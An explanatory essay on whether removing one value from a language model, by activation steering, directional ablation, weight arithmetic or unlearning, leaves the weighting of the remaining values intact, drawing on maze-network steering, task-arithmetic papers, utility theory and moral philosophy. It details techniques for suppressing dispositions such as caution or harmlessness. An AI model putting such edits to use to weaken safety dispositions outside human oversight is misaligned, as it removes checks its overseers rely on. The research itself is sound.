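# Removing one value from a language model: does the balance among the others survive?

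## What it means to remove one value from a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its answers usually reflect several tendencies at once. It tends to give people what they ask for, but it also tends to hold back when an answer could do harm. When such tendencies conflict, the answer depends on how much each one counts. Researchers can now weaken a single tendency in a trained model with fairly little computation. Those who plan to remove one this way usually assume that the others will keep trading off against each other as they did before. An early result from a much simpler network, one that solves mazes, made this assumption look plausible.

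### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through a maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and does not process language. It takes a small picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for five actions, which are a step in one of four directions or no step. Another team had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

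Going to the cheese and going to the top right therefore earned the same reward. Mini and colleagues pulled the two apart by putting the cheese anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, and in others it passed the cheese by and headed for the corner. The choice was far from random. Using three distances in the maze, a simple statistical model predicted it with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Cheese won more often when it lay close to the fork in the path, or close to the corner. So the network had at least two pursuits, in the thin sense that its outputs took the mouse to two kinds of place. (Even this simplifies a little, since in a few mazes the mouse ended up at neither.)

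The researchers then tried to remove one pursuit. They fed the network two pictures of the same maze, with the mouse at the start in both and the cheese in only one. For each picture, they recorded the activations about halfway through the network, which are the 32,768 numbers that one layer passes to the next. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese to get the "cheese vector". They then ran the network with the cheese in view and subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this restores the no-cheese activations, so success there would be trivial. The activations differ at every other square, so the subtraction might not have a sensible effect there.

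The blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* tested the effect of subtracting a "cheese vector" from the network's activations in 100 mazes. At the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner part, the median probability of the step towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the step towards the corner rose, and the other actions hardly changed. A random vector of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network alone.

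The figures aren't quite enough to show that the pursuit of the cheese disappeared while the pursuit of the corner stayed exactly the same. Probabilities add up to one, so if the cheese path loses probability and the other actions keep theirs, the corner path has to gain. That gain would look the same whether the pull of the corner had grown, shrunk a little or stayed the same.

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, soon reported a second vector. He computed it as the difference in activations between a maze and a version of the same maze with a path to the top-right corner. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse to the corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which Turner described as roughly additive. Mini and colleagues wrote that they had not expected the two vectors to work without interfering with each other, though they qualified the claim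 with "sometimes" in the appendix heading. The vectors' effects were also asymmetric, which Turner could not explain. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect.

It is also unclear what the subtraction removed. In many mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese, although in a few it did not. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its old position. The subtraction therefore seems to have stopped the network from detecting cheese in one part of the image, rather than removing its tendency to seek cheese. A reader commenting on Turner's post similarly suggested that the top-right vector may change what the network perceives (an open path to the corner) without changing its values. In the discussion of the earlier post, one reply argued that any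 "motivation" in a network must consist of simple operations of this kind, so a circuit that tracks the cheese is part of the cheese-seeking. That seems right, but the distinction between perception and values still matters for removal, because a model that fails to register one sort of occasion for caution may still be cautious when a different cue appears.

From these results the team proposed the "algebraic value editing conjecture", which holds that it is possible "to deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties, without retraining the model". They would run a model on prompts that invite nice and not-nice replies, take the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and add that vector to the model's activations in later runs. Turner was ambivalent about strong versions of the conjecture. In early 2023 his probability that such edits could quickly remove or modify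 values in language models fell from 60% to 35%, then rose to 65%.

Turner also noted that if n such vectors combine cleanly, including or leaving out each one gives at least 2ⁿ configurations of a model. Ten vectors would give at least 1,024. This count is useful only if including or leaving out one vector doesn't change the effects of the others.

The maze network cannot show whether that holds for a balance among values, because it had only two main pursuits, and removing one leaves nothing to weigh the other against. A later master's project at the University of Cape Town, *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, used a game with three keys and a gem as targets. The network reused the same channels for different targets, at different levels of activation. In a maze without locks, where the order no longer mattered, the agent still took the blue key first about 93% of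 the time. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer, a change not aimed at any particular target, made it take the green key first instead, up to 94% of the time. Steering towards or away from one particular target, as in the earlier maze work, was much less effective. This is one small network, and the constants pushed its activations outside their usual range, but the result is a reason not to generalise too quickly from the cheese vector.

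### Values, activations and trait directions

In a language model, a disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, such as a tendency to write short answers. A value is a disposition that favours some outcomes over others and can conflict with other such dispositions, as honesty can with helpfulness. Neither term implies anything about inner experience. The relative weighting of two values is how much one counts against the other when they favour different responses. It can be observed only in those cases, just as the mouse's priorities could be observed only at the fork.

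A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer uses the list to compute a result, which it adds back to the list. This running total is called the residual stream. The layers pass information to one another through this stream, so it is a convenient place to intervene. The maze network has no such persistent stream, as Turner pointed out, so its behaviour under editing is at best a hint about language models.

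A trait direction is a vector in these activations that tracks or controls how strongly a trait is expressed. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give a standard recipe. Collect one set of prompts that bring the trait out and another set that do not. At a chosen layer, record the activations h at the last token of each user message, average them within each set, and subtract:

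v = (mean of h over prompts with the trait) − (mean of h over prompts without it)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction d of length one. To find a direction for brevity, Glass and colleagues contrasted prompts that invite long answers with prompts that ask for a very brief summary. The cheese vector is calculated the same way, but with a single example on each side. Averaging over many examples cancels accidental differences between individual prompts, but anything that differs consistently between the two sets also ends up in v. If all the honest examples are also blunt, the honesty direction will contain some bluntness.

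The recipe assumes that models represent traits as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reviews this "linear representation hypothesis" and relies on a weak form of it, namely that the structure is close enough to linear, in enough cases, for interventions to work. There are known exceptions, such as some models' representation of the days of the week as a circle.

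### Four ways to remove a disposition

The cheese vector method uses subtractive steering, which replaces the activations h with h − αd while the model runs, where α sets the strength. The weights don't change, so turning the steering off restores the original model. Steering subtracts the same amount regardless of how much of the trait is present. Suppose one sentence produces a component of 3 along d and another produces 0.5. Subtracting 2 leaves 1 in the first and −1.5 in the second, so the trait remains in the first and turns into something like its opposite in the second.

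Projection, or directional ablation, avoids this by removing exactly what is there. It replaces h with h − d(dᵀh), where dᵀh is the size of the component along d, and so leaves zero along d in both of the cases above. Because the operation is linear, one can make it permanent by replacing every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − d(dᵀW). The layers then no longer write anything along d. Everything perpendicular to d stays in place, possibly including other routes to the same behaviour. *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how models represent different kinds of good, found that plain projection gave no reliable results in its validation tests, so its experiments used a doubled version that reverses the component instead of zeroing it.

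Clearing a direction from a model's weights does not necessarily remove the disposition, because further training can restore the behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact. Glass and colleagues built a stronger brevity direction into the weights of five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. They then gave the models ordinary further training on question-and-answer data. In one model the answers went back to 128.2 tokens, slightly above the original 126.5, while in others they stayed short. A disposition that the researchers had suppressed by projection also largely returned. Yet across all runs, the training undid only 0.4% of the edit to the weights on average. It is still unclear whether the training built the behaviour anew or drew on circuitry that the edit had never touched.

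Weight arithmetic changes a model's parameters directly. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) until it shows the disposition strongly, and record how every parameter changed. Subtracting a multiple of that change from the original model should then push the model away from that disposition. The maze team's blog post called this a "dual" of its own technique, which uses differences between activations rather than weights. Weight arithmetic needs no intervention while the model runs. But it subtracts everything that fine-tuning changed, including anything the examples taught by accident, and it depends on the model's existing disposition being stored in much the same way as the one that fine-tuning produced.

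Steering and weight changes also differ in which part of a layer's output they can change. A layer takes in the residual stream x and outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is the layer's own contribution. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that changing the layer's weights alters F(x) but leaves x unchanged, while steering after the layer acts on the whole sum. If an earlier layer has already written the trait into x, editing this layer's weights can at most make F(x) offset it.

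The remaining option is further training, with examples or rewards that discourage the disposition. This is usually called unlearning when the aim is for the model to lose a specified behaviour or piece of knowledge, ideally as though it had never learned it. Training can affect dispositions that no single direction captures, but it guarantees very little about what else stays the same, since any parameter may change. Ostermann and colleagues note that full fine-tuning is prone to erasing earlier abilities and causing unintended drift in behaviour, and that it is hard to reverse. They rate steering better on both specificity and reversibility, but find the evidence mixed or thin on its composability, meaning whether several changes combine without harming each other.

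Specificity in that comparison means little spillover into unrelated behaviour, and studies often check it by testing general ability. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) treats harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty as separate parts of a model, each tied to its own attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and intervenes on each set of heads. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had an error score of 10.14 when predicting ordinary text, both before and after the intervention for each value. The score was also 10.14 when the intervention targeted randomly chosen heads. This test shows that the model still handles ordinary text, but it could miss a change in how the model weighs honesty against helpfulness.

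### Why remove a value at all

Suppose a developer finds that an assistant praises bad business plans because its tendency to please users keeps outweighing its honesty. The developer could strengthen honesty, but it would then also weigh more against tact and keeping confidences, where the balance may have been fine. Adding a new value creates new conflicts with all the existing ones. Removing the tendency to please looks simpler because, in principle, it affects only the conflicts that involve that tendency.

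There is some evidence that strengthening one value can weaken another. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model's score on a test of compassion towards animals fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after training on a dataset meant to make it more helpful. Training on programming tasks made no significant difference, so further training in itself did not cause the drop. But the paper used only one dataset to represent helpfulness, and the drop may be partly due to that dataset's peculiarities. Strong steering can also lower scores. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) steered models towards Chinese social values and found that scores dropped sharply once the strength went above 1, on a range up to 5.

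However, the compassion result also gives a reason to doubt the case for removal. If strengthening one disposition can weaken another, removing one might shift the others too. The case for removal depends on the separability assumption, which is that removing one value from a model leaves the relative weighting of the remaining values unchanged. If that holds, the developer's assistant would still balance caution and helpfulness the same way on a borderline medical question after losing its tendency to please.

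## The separability assumption stated exactly

To speak of how much one value counts against another is to treat values as if they had weights. Writing the weights into a formula gives the separability assumption an exact meaning. Suppose a model can either comply with a request or refuse it. The log-odds of complying are the natural logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing. They are 0 when the two are equally likely, and positive when the model is more likely to comply. Suppose also that the log-odds are a weighted sum over the model's values:

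log-odds = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The score sᵢ is how strongly value i favours complying with this request. It is negative if the value favours refusing, and zero if the value doesn't bear on the request. The weight wᵢ is how much the value counts, and it is the same for every request. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ). Real models may depart from this formula in many ways, but it is the simplest case in which the assumption could be true.

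### Three values and two requests

Suppose helpfulness has weight 2, caution 3 and honesty 1. In request A, a user asks for information that is useful but could do harm. Complying scores 1 on helpfulness, −1 on caution and 0 on honesty, so the log-odds of complying are 2 − 3 = −1 and the probability is 0.27. In request B, a user wants help with a cover letter that exaggerates their experience. Complying scores 1 on helpfulness, 0 on caution and −1 on honesty, so the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1 and the probability is 0.73.

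Removing caution sets its weight to zero. The log-odds for request A rise to 2 and the probability of complying rises to 0.88, while the probability for request B stays at 0.73. The model now usually complies with request A, which it used to refuse. The separability assumption still holds, because it only requires the other weights to stay the same, and helpfulness still has weight 2 and honesty weight 1. The developer wanted behavior on request A to change, so that change is not evidence for or against the assumption. Testing the assumption requires a conflict that doesn't involve the removed value, like request B.

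Now suppose that 0.6 of honesty's weight depends on caution, perhaps because the model learned to be honest partly as a way of avoiding harm. Removing caution then cuts honesty's weight from 1 to 0.4, which raises the log-odds for request B to 1.6 and the probability of complying to 0.83. Helpfulness now counts five times as much as honesty, up from twice as much. The probability of complying with request A still ends up at 0.88, so a developer who tested only requests of that kind would miss the change.

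A single request like B may not be enough either. Suppose the probability of complying with it fell to 0.62 after the removal, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.5. Honesty's weight might have risen to 1.5, or the weights of helpfulness and honesty might both have halved. Halving both would keep their ratio at two to one, making the model less decisive without changing its priorities. A request with a more serious deception, where honesty has a score of −2, would distinguish the two explanations. Its log-odds were 0 before the removal, and would stay at 0 if both weights had halved but fall to −1 if honesty's weight had risen.

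From the model's conduct, we can also infer only the product of a value's weight and its score, not either one separately. If removing caution made the model worse at noticing that the cover letter was misleading, it would comply more often because honesty's score had shrunk, even though honesty's weight had not. The same problem arose with the cheese vector, which seemed to affect what the maze network detected rather than what it pursued. A partial check is to ask the edited model whether the letter is misleading.

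### Four premises

Removing a value from a network preserves the other weights if four things are true:

1. Each value has an identifiable part in the network, such as a direction in the activations or a set of attention heads, and removing that part removes the value.
2. Removing that part takes nothing from the other values.
3. The later layers add up the contributions of the values, so losing one contribution leaves the others as they were.
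4. The weights of the remaining values do not depend on the removed value.

If a value has no single identifiable part, the removal may be incomplete. Suppose caution works through several routes and the developer finds only some of them, so its weight falls from 3 to 1 instead of to 0. The probability of complying with request A then rises to 0.73, not to the 0.88 expected from full removal. The balance between helpfulness and honesty may be intact, but the experiment has not tested what happens when caution is gone.

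The part of the model that produces caution may also help produce honesty, in which case removing it weakens both. Or honesty's own part may remain intact while the model gives honesty less weight, because that weight depended on caution. Both cases can lead to the same conduct, with request B moving to 0.83. A more precise edit might solve the first problem by removing caution's share of the common part and sparing the rest, but it won't solve the second, because honesty's weight depends on caution itself.

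Contributions can also fail to add up even when every weight stays the same. Suppose request C asks for a leaflet that sells a risky remedy with false claims. Helpfulness has a score of 1, caution −1 and honesty −2. In the additive model the log-odds are 2 − 3 − 2 = −3. But if the later layers limit the sum of the negative contributions to −3, the log-odds are −1, and honesty makes no difference because caution alone reaches the limit. Once caution is removed, honesty counts in full and lowers the log-odds from 2 to 0. Requests A and B never exceed the limit, so neither would reveal it.

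In the last step of a language model, the log-odds between two possible next tokens are a weighted sum of the final activations, apart from a rescaling. But the layers before that step are not linear, and an edit made halfway through the network passes through many of them.

### The four-cell comparison

Two values interact if the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Measuring this takes four versions of the model: one with neither value removed, one without the first, one without the second, and one without both. If L is the log-odds in each version, then

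interaction = L(both removed) − L(first removed) − L(second removed) + L(neither removed)

For request B, with caution and honesty as the two values, the example gives these log-odds:

| Version of the model | Weights independent | 0.6 of honesty's weight depends on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither removed | 1 | 1 |
| Caution removed | 1 | 1.6 |
| Honesty removed | 2 | 2 |
| Both removed | 2 | 2 |
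| Interaction | 0 | −0.6 |

In the right-hand column, removing caution adds 0.6 and removing honesty adds 1, but removing both adds only 1. The 0.6 of honesty's contribution that depends on caution is included in both separate effects, so their sum counts it twice.

For request B, comparing the first two rows is enough to show that something has changed. The four-cell comparison is more useful for a request like C, where caution is relevant and removing it should change the answer. It shows how much honesty counts with caution present and with caution removed. With the limit on objections, these amounts are 0 and 2, so the interaction is 2.

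An interaction of zero does not prove separability. Suppose removing caution also lowers helpfulness from 2 to 1.7, whether or not honesty is present. The four log-odds for request B become 1, 0.7, 2 and 1.7. The interaction between caution and honesty is zero, but the balance between helpfulness and honesty has shifted. A full test needs both the four cells and the direct comparison on requests like B.

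Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. In the purely additive model, the log-odds for request C are −3 with both values present, 0 without caution, −1 without honesty and 2 without either, so there is no interaction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.05, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.88. Removing honesty raises the probability by 22 percentage points when caution is present and by 38 when it is absent. This apparent interaction of 16 points comes entirely from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. Many experiments report percentages of responses, so a small interaction in those figures may mean little.

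Psychologists who study causal judgment have met a similar problem. Novick and Cheng (2004), in *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence*, criticise theories in which people infer directly from observed patterns that two causes interact. They instead start from unobserved causal powers and derive the conditions under which such a pattern does imply an interaction. An experiment on a model similarly has to start from an assumption about what independent values would produce.

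### When preferences add up

Economists asked long ago when a sum can represent a person's preferences. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1960) treats choices made up of independent factors as one of three settings for a numerical measure of utility. The central condition is preferential independence. Suppose a tenant compares flats by rent, commute and daylight. If two flats get the same daylight, the amount should not affect which one the tenant prefers. The condition fails if the tenant would accept a longer commute for a lower rent when both flats are bright, but not when both are dark.

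Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, state the condition formally. Take two options that agree on one factor, and change that factor to the same new level in both. The preference between them must not reverse. With three or more factors that matter, and some technical conditions such as continuity, it follows that a sum can represent the preferences:

V(x) = V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

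Here Vᵢ gives the contribution of factor i. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later made such independence conditions a standard tool of decision analysis, where analysts check them before adding scores for objectives like cost and safety.

With only two factors this condition is too weak, and the theory needs another, such as the Thomsen condition. Here (a, q) is an option with level a of the first factor and level q of the second. Suppose (a, q) is as good as (b, p), and (b, r) is as good as (c, q). If the contributions add, then (a, r) must be as good as (c, p), because adding the two equations cancels the contributions of b and q. With two factors, one must therefore test whether trade-offs are consistent with one another. A third factor allows a more direct test, in which one factor is held fixed while one observes the balance between the other two. A model with three values allows a comparable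 test, but the maze network did not, because it had only two pursuits.

Preferential independence is weaker than what removal requires, because it concerns only the choices of one unchanged agent. A model could satisfy it perfectly, with weights of 2, 3 and 1 on every request, even if 0.6 of honesty's weight of 1 depended on caution. The model's behaviour wouldn't reveal that dependence while caution stayed in place. Behavioural tests of the intact model can therefore show that its values combine additively, but not that the other weights would stay the same if one value were removed.

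Even for an unchanged agent, additivity in one region doesn't guarantee additivity everywhere. Chateauneuf and Wakker give examples of preferences that have an additive formula around every point but no single formula that works everywhere. Wakker had proved earlier that this can't happen when every combination of factor levels is available. The requests a language model receives probably don't contain every combination of scores, so one set of weights might work well for medical questions and another for business questions, with no single set that works for both.

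### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers have argued about the same kind of sum, though they ask what makes actions right or wrong. Their disputes are useful here because philosophers have worked out in detail how a consideration can fail to make a fixed contribution.

A common method in ethics is to compare two cases that differ in a single feature. James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems morally worse, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die does not in itself matter morally in euthanasia either. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that such arguments tacitly assume that moral considerations combine by addition. If the importance of this distinction depends on the other facts of a case, it might make no difference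 in the drowning case and a large one elsewhere. The corresponding mistake with a language model would be to remove caution on one set of requests, find that honesty is unaffected, and conclude that honesty never depends on caution.

A view inspired by Kant illustrates the kind of dependence Kagan had in mind. On this view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. A four-cell comparison of virtue and happiness would therefore show a strong interaction, which cannot be produced by adding a fixed value for virtue to a fixed value for happiness.

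But Brown (2020) points out in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that one can recover additivity by dividing the whole into different parts. The simple sum counts some things twice when the parts overlap. In the extreme case, a statement X combined with itself is still only X, so the simple sum would give X twice its own value, which is possible only if that value is zero. To value X and Y together, Brown's corrected rule adds to the value of X only the value of the part of Y that does not overlap with X. This makes additivity compatible with the Kantian view, so Brown suggests that the mistake Kagan identified should have been called the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

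Brown argues that additivity is a substantive claim, and not just a result of how we describe the parts, only when at least some of the parts can exist on their own. A pedal can exist without a bicycle, for example, but nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red. Additivity is a substantive claim for proposals to remove a value, because they treat values like pedals, as parts that one can take away while the rest keeps working. A developer could make the values add up by defining "honesty as supported by caution" as a value in its own right, but removing caution would then remove this value too.

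No choice of weights can reproduce certain interactions. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling discusses a case from John Horty about whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but together they are less unpleasant than either alone. Suppose one ought to run if it is both hot and raining, or if it is neither, but not otherwise. Let x₁ be 1 if it is hot and −1 if it isn't, let x₂ do the same for rain, and look for weights such that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least zero exactly when one ought to run. Heat without rain requires w₁ − w₂ < 0. Rain without heat requires w₂ − w₁ < 0. Adding the two gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist. In machine learning terms, no straight line separates the cases where one ought to run from those where one ought not, but a network with several layers can easily compute the function. So the architecture of a language model doesn't force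 its values to combine by addition.

Defenders of additivity reply that the basic reason against running is discomfort, and that heat and rain matter only through the discomfort they cause. Keeling accepts that this reply is not obviously ad hoc. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, also starts from ultimate bearers of value and defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features. For a model, the reply would mean that the values on the developer's list may interact even though some more basic set of dispositions is additive. That may be true, but it is little help to someone who wants to remove a value from the original list.

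### Holism and its critics

Keeling defines reasons as separable if neither the existence nor the weight of one depends on the others. Jonathan Dancy, a prominent critic of moral principles, denies that reasons are separable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes his view, holism about reasons, as the claim that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason for the opposite. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, and the offence is then a "defeater". The humour may count only if the audience is receptive, which makes the receptive audience an "enabler". A gloomy mood that needs breaking may make the humour count for more, which makes the mood an "intensifier".

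In the example where honesty loses 0.6 of its weight, caution is an intensifier of honesty. Caution does not bear directly on request B, but it raises the weight of honesty, which does. Someone who looked only for conflicts between the two values would miss this connection, because they never conflict in that example.

Several philosophers, including Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz, reply that Dancy has described the reasons too narrowly. They say the full reason is that the remark is funny, inoffensive and welcome to this audience, and that this always counts in favour of making it. Dancy rejects the reply, and another critic worries that such detailed reasons would seldom recur. The same worry applies to a model. If each value includes everything that affects its weight, there may be as many values as situations, and there would be little point in removing one.

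Another reply, from Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, grants that reasons vary with context but holds that a finite set of rules could still describe which features defeat or strengthen which reasons. Similarly, if removing caution reliably weakened honesty by 0.6, a developer could remove caution and then strengthen honesty by 0.6. Separability would be false, but the damage would be predictable. However, someone would have to measure every such dependence, and avoiding that work was much of the appeal of removal.

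Selim Berker raises a more basic objection, arguing that if no finite rule turns a set of reasons into a verdict, it is unclear what it means for something to count in favour of an action. Similarly, if a model's choices followed no stable rule for combining values, there would be no weights to preserve, so separability would be undefined rather than false.

A critic of separability also doesn't need to be a holist about everything. Cullity (2018), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, argues that some considerations vary in whether they count for or against an action and others do not. Likewise, a model might have some values whose weights are fixed and others whose weights depend on other values, so that removing one value is safe and removing another is not. Variation with context doesn't refute separability by itself. If honesty counted for more in medical questions than in fiction,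 removing caution would still be harmless as long as that difference didn't depend on caution.

### A theorem about small interventions

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* argues formally that interventions on several values can be combined without interfering with each other. Let h be the activations of all the attention heads, and let Vₖ be a score for how strongly the model's output expresses value k. An intervention adds Δh to h. The argument makes three assumptions.

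The first is local linearity, which means that for a limited change the score responds almost in proportion:

Vₖ(h + Δh) = Vₖ(h) + ∇Vₖ · Δh + o(‖Δh‖)

The gradient ∇Vₖ measures how fast the score changes as each activation changes. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than the intervention as the intervention approaches zero. The second assumption, sparse localisation, is that only a small set of heads has a noticeable effect on each value. The third, weak cross-value coupling, is that any two values share few heads and that their gradients within those heads do not point in strongly opposed directions.

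Now let Δh⁽ᵏ⁾ be an intervention that strengthens value k, and combine several of these with coefficients αₖ that are not negative and add up to 1. The theorem gives the new score of value j:

Vⱼ(h + Δh) = Vⱼ(h) + αⱼcⱼ + Σ αₖεⱼₖ + o(‖Δh‖)

The sum runs over all values other than j. Here cⱼ is the positive effect of value j's own intervention, and εⱼₖ is the spillover from the intervention on value k, which the paper assumes is much smaller. In its proof, the paper substitutes the combined change into the linear approximation, splits the result into these two kinds of term, and concludes that every value's score rises.

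That conclusion needs the spillovers to be small in total, not just individually. With six values and equal coefficients, one direct effect must outweigh five spillovers, so if all five are negative, their average size must be less than a fifth of cⱼ. Separability concerns the case where αⱼ is zero because the developer wants to leave value j alone. The score for value j then changes by the spillovers and the error term. Under the theorem, that change is small but not necessarily zero.

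The coupling assumption also limits only how far two gradients may oppose each other, not how closely they may align. Alignment is harmless or even welcome when values are being strengthened, since a push towards one also helps the other, but it is a problem for removal, because removing one value then weakens the other. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions for harmlessness and helpfulness are clearly aligned, with an average angle of about 64 degrees in the heads they share.

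The values also share many heads. The study assigns each value the top 15% of heads, about 154 of this model's 1,024. Harmlessness shares 95 of its heads with honesty and 86 with helpfulness. In each pair, more than half of one value's heads therefore also belong to the other, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption of sparse overlap. The paper mentions "substantial overlap" when explaining why suppressing the heads for one value also affected others.

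The paper's steering results only partly fit the conclusion. When the researchers strengthened several values at once, most scores rose, but harmlessness in Qwen3-8B, another small open model, fell from 0.66 to 0.56, 0.60 and 0.60 at three increasing strengths, where the theorem predicts a rise. The paper suggests that stronger interventions may amplify interactions between values. These figures don't show that, because the weakest intervention produced the largest drop, and with only 200 questions some of the differences could be chance.

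Finally, the theorem is about scores for single values, not about weights. A model could answer ordinary questions honestly as often as before, yet choose helpfulness over honesty more often when the two conflict. So even a perfect result on the scores would not test request B.

### From a small change to complete removal

The theorem covers only additions, because its coefficients are never negative. This restriction matters little for small changes, because reversing the sign of Δh reverses the sign of each linear term. Subtracting a little caution therefore lowers caution and moves the other scores by small amounts. Large interventions are the problem. The error shrinks faster than the intervention, but it can still be large when the intervention is large, and the theorem sets no limit on it at any particular strength.

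Suppose that removing a fraction t of caution raises the log-odds of complying with request B by 0.6t². A developer who removes a tenth of caution raises the log-odds by 0.006, and the probability of complying stays at 0.73. No realistic experiment would detect the difference. Even if the developer measured it exactly and multiplied by ten, the forecast for complete removal would be log-odds of 1.06 and a probability of 0.74, while the true values are 1.6 and 0.83. The forecast is too low because the effect grows with the square of t, smoothly but very slowly near zero.

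The small result can sometimes extend to the large one. Complete removal can be treated as a long series of small steps, with the total effect on honesty equal to the sum of the effects at each step. If the spillover onto honesty is small at every step, and the steps are fine enough for the linear approximation to hold, the total is also small. This requires the assumptions to hold at every point between the intact model and the model without caution, but the angles between value directions, which the paper cites in support of weak coupling, come only from the intact model.

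The assumptions are least certain at the points furthest from the intact model. Training shaped the later layers to handle the activations that normally reach them, and completely removing a value may produce activations that never occurred in training. A low-strength steering experiment can therefore support separability for mild adjustments, but testing removal requires removing the value and then presenting the model with conflicts among the remaining values.

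## Evidence that traits add and subtract

The best evidence that traits are separable comes from experiments that change two traits at once, in which each change has roughly the same effect as it does alone. In the earliest of these, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues edited a network's weights using "task vectors", the changes in weights from fine-tuning on each task. Adding the task vectors of several tasks to the original network made it better at all of them. Subtracting one made the network worse at that task and changed its performance on other tasks much less.

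In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on toxic comments. They then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before. So weight arithmetic can remove most of a disposition. But predicting Wikipedia text tests only general ability, so this result doesn't show whether the model's other dispositions changed.

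### A formal condition for weight arithmetic

Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez, Alessandro Favero and Pascal Frossard asked what must be true of a network for this arithmetic to work. Their answer, in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), is a property they call weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x with weights θ. Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning, τₜ the task vector for task t, αₜ its strength, and Dₜ the set of inputs that belong to that task. The network is disentangled if

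f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ)

where gₜ is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the sets. In other words, the task vector for recognising cars changes what the network does with pictures of cars and nothing else. Pretrained image models came close to meeting this condition, while networks with random starting weights did not, so the property seems to come from pretraining.

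In the earlier example of a model with helpfulness, caution and honesty, suppose the task vector for caution affects only requests that could do harm. Subtracting it then leaves the output for the exaggerated cover letter unchanged, with a 0.73 probability of complying. Separability requires less than this, only that the ratio of helpfulness to honesty stay the same, so it would also hold if each lost half its weight.

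However, the definition assumes that the sets Dₜ do not overlap. That is reasonable for cars and handwritten digits, which rarely appear in the same picture. For any one input, at most one term of the sum is nonzero, so two tasks never affect the same output. The domains of values do overlap, because helpfulness bears on almost every request. The leaflet that sells a risky remedy with false claims belongs to the domains of helpfulness, caution and honesty at once, and the condition does not cover such cases. A model could therefore be perfectly disentangled across tasks and still have values that interact whenever they apply to the same request.

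### Ten personality vectors

More recent work applies the same arithmetic to activations and to traits that do appear in the same answer. The Big Five model in psychology describes personality along five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed a trait direction for each end of each dimension in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Extraversion, for example, has an "outgoing" direction and a "solitary" one.

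For each of the ten traits, a stronger language model wrote forty questions and five pairs of opposing instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it. The researchers derived the vectors from Qwen's answers to half of the questions under both kinds of instruction and kept the other half for testing. They then added multiples of each vector at layer 20, and another model scored the answers for the trait from 0 to 100. As a check, three human experts rated 200 responses, and their ratings correlated with the scoring model's at 0.91 on average.

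Scaling a trait's vector mostly changed its score as expected. The score for "outgoing" was 45.4 without steering. It fell to 23.2 when the researchers subtracted the vector once, and rose to 85.0 and 97.7 when they added it once and twice. Other traits responded less. "Dependable" started at 93.5, which left little room to rise, and stayed there however much of its vector they added. "Self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. On an outside benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering scored 9.60 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning.

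To test combinations of vectors, Feng and colleagues turned a standard personality questionnaire into everyday scenarios. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Adding the outgoing vector and subtracting the compassionate one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

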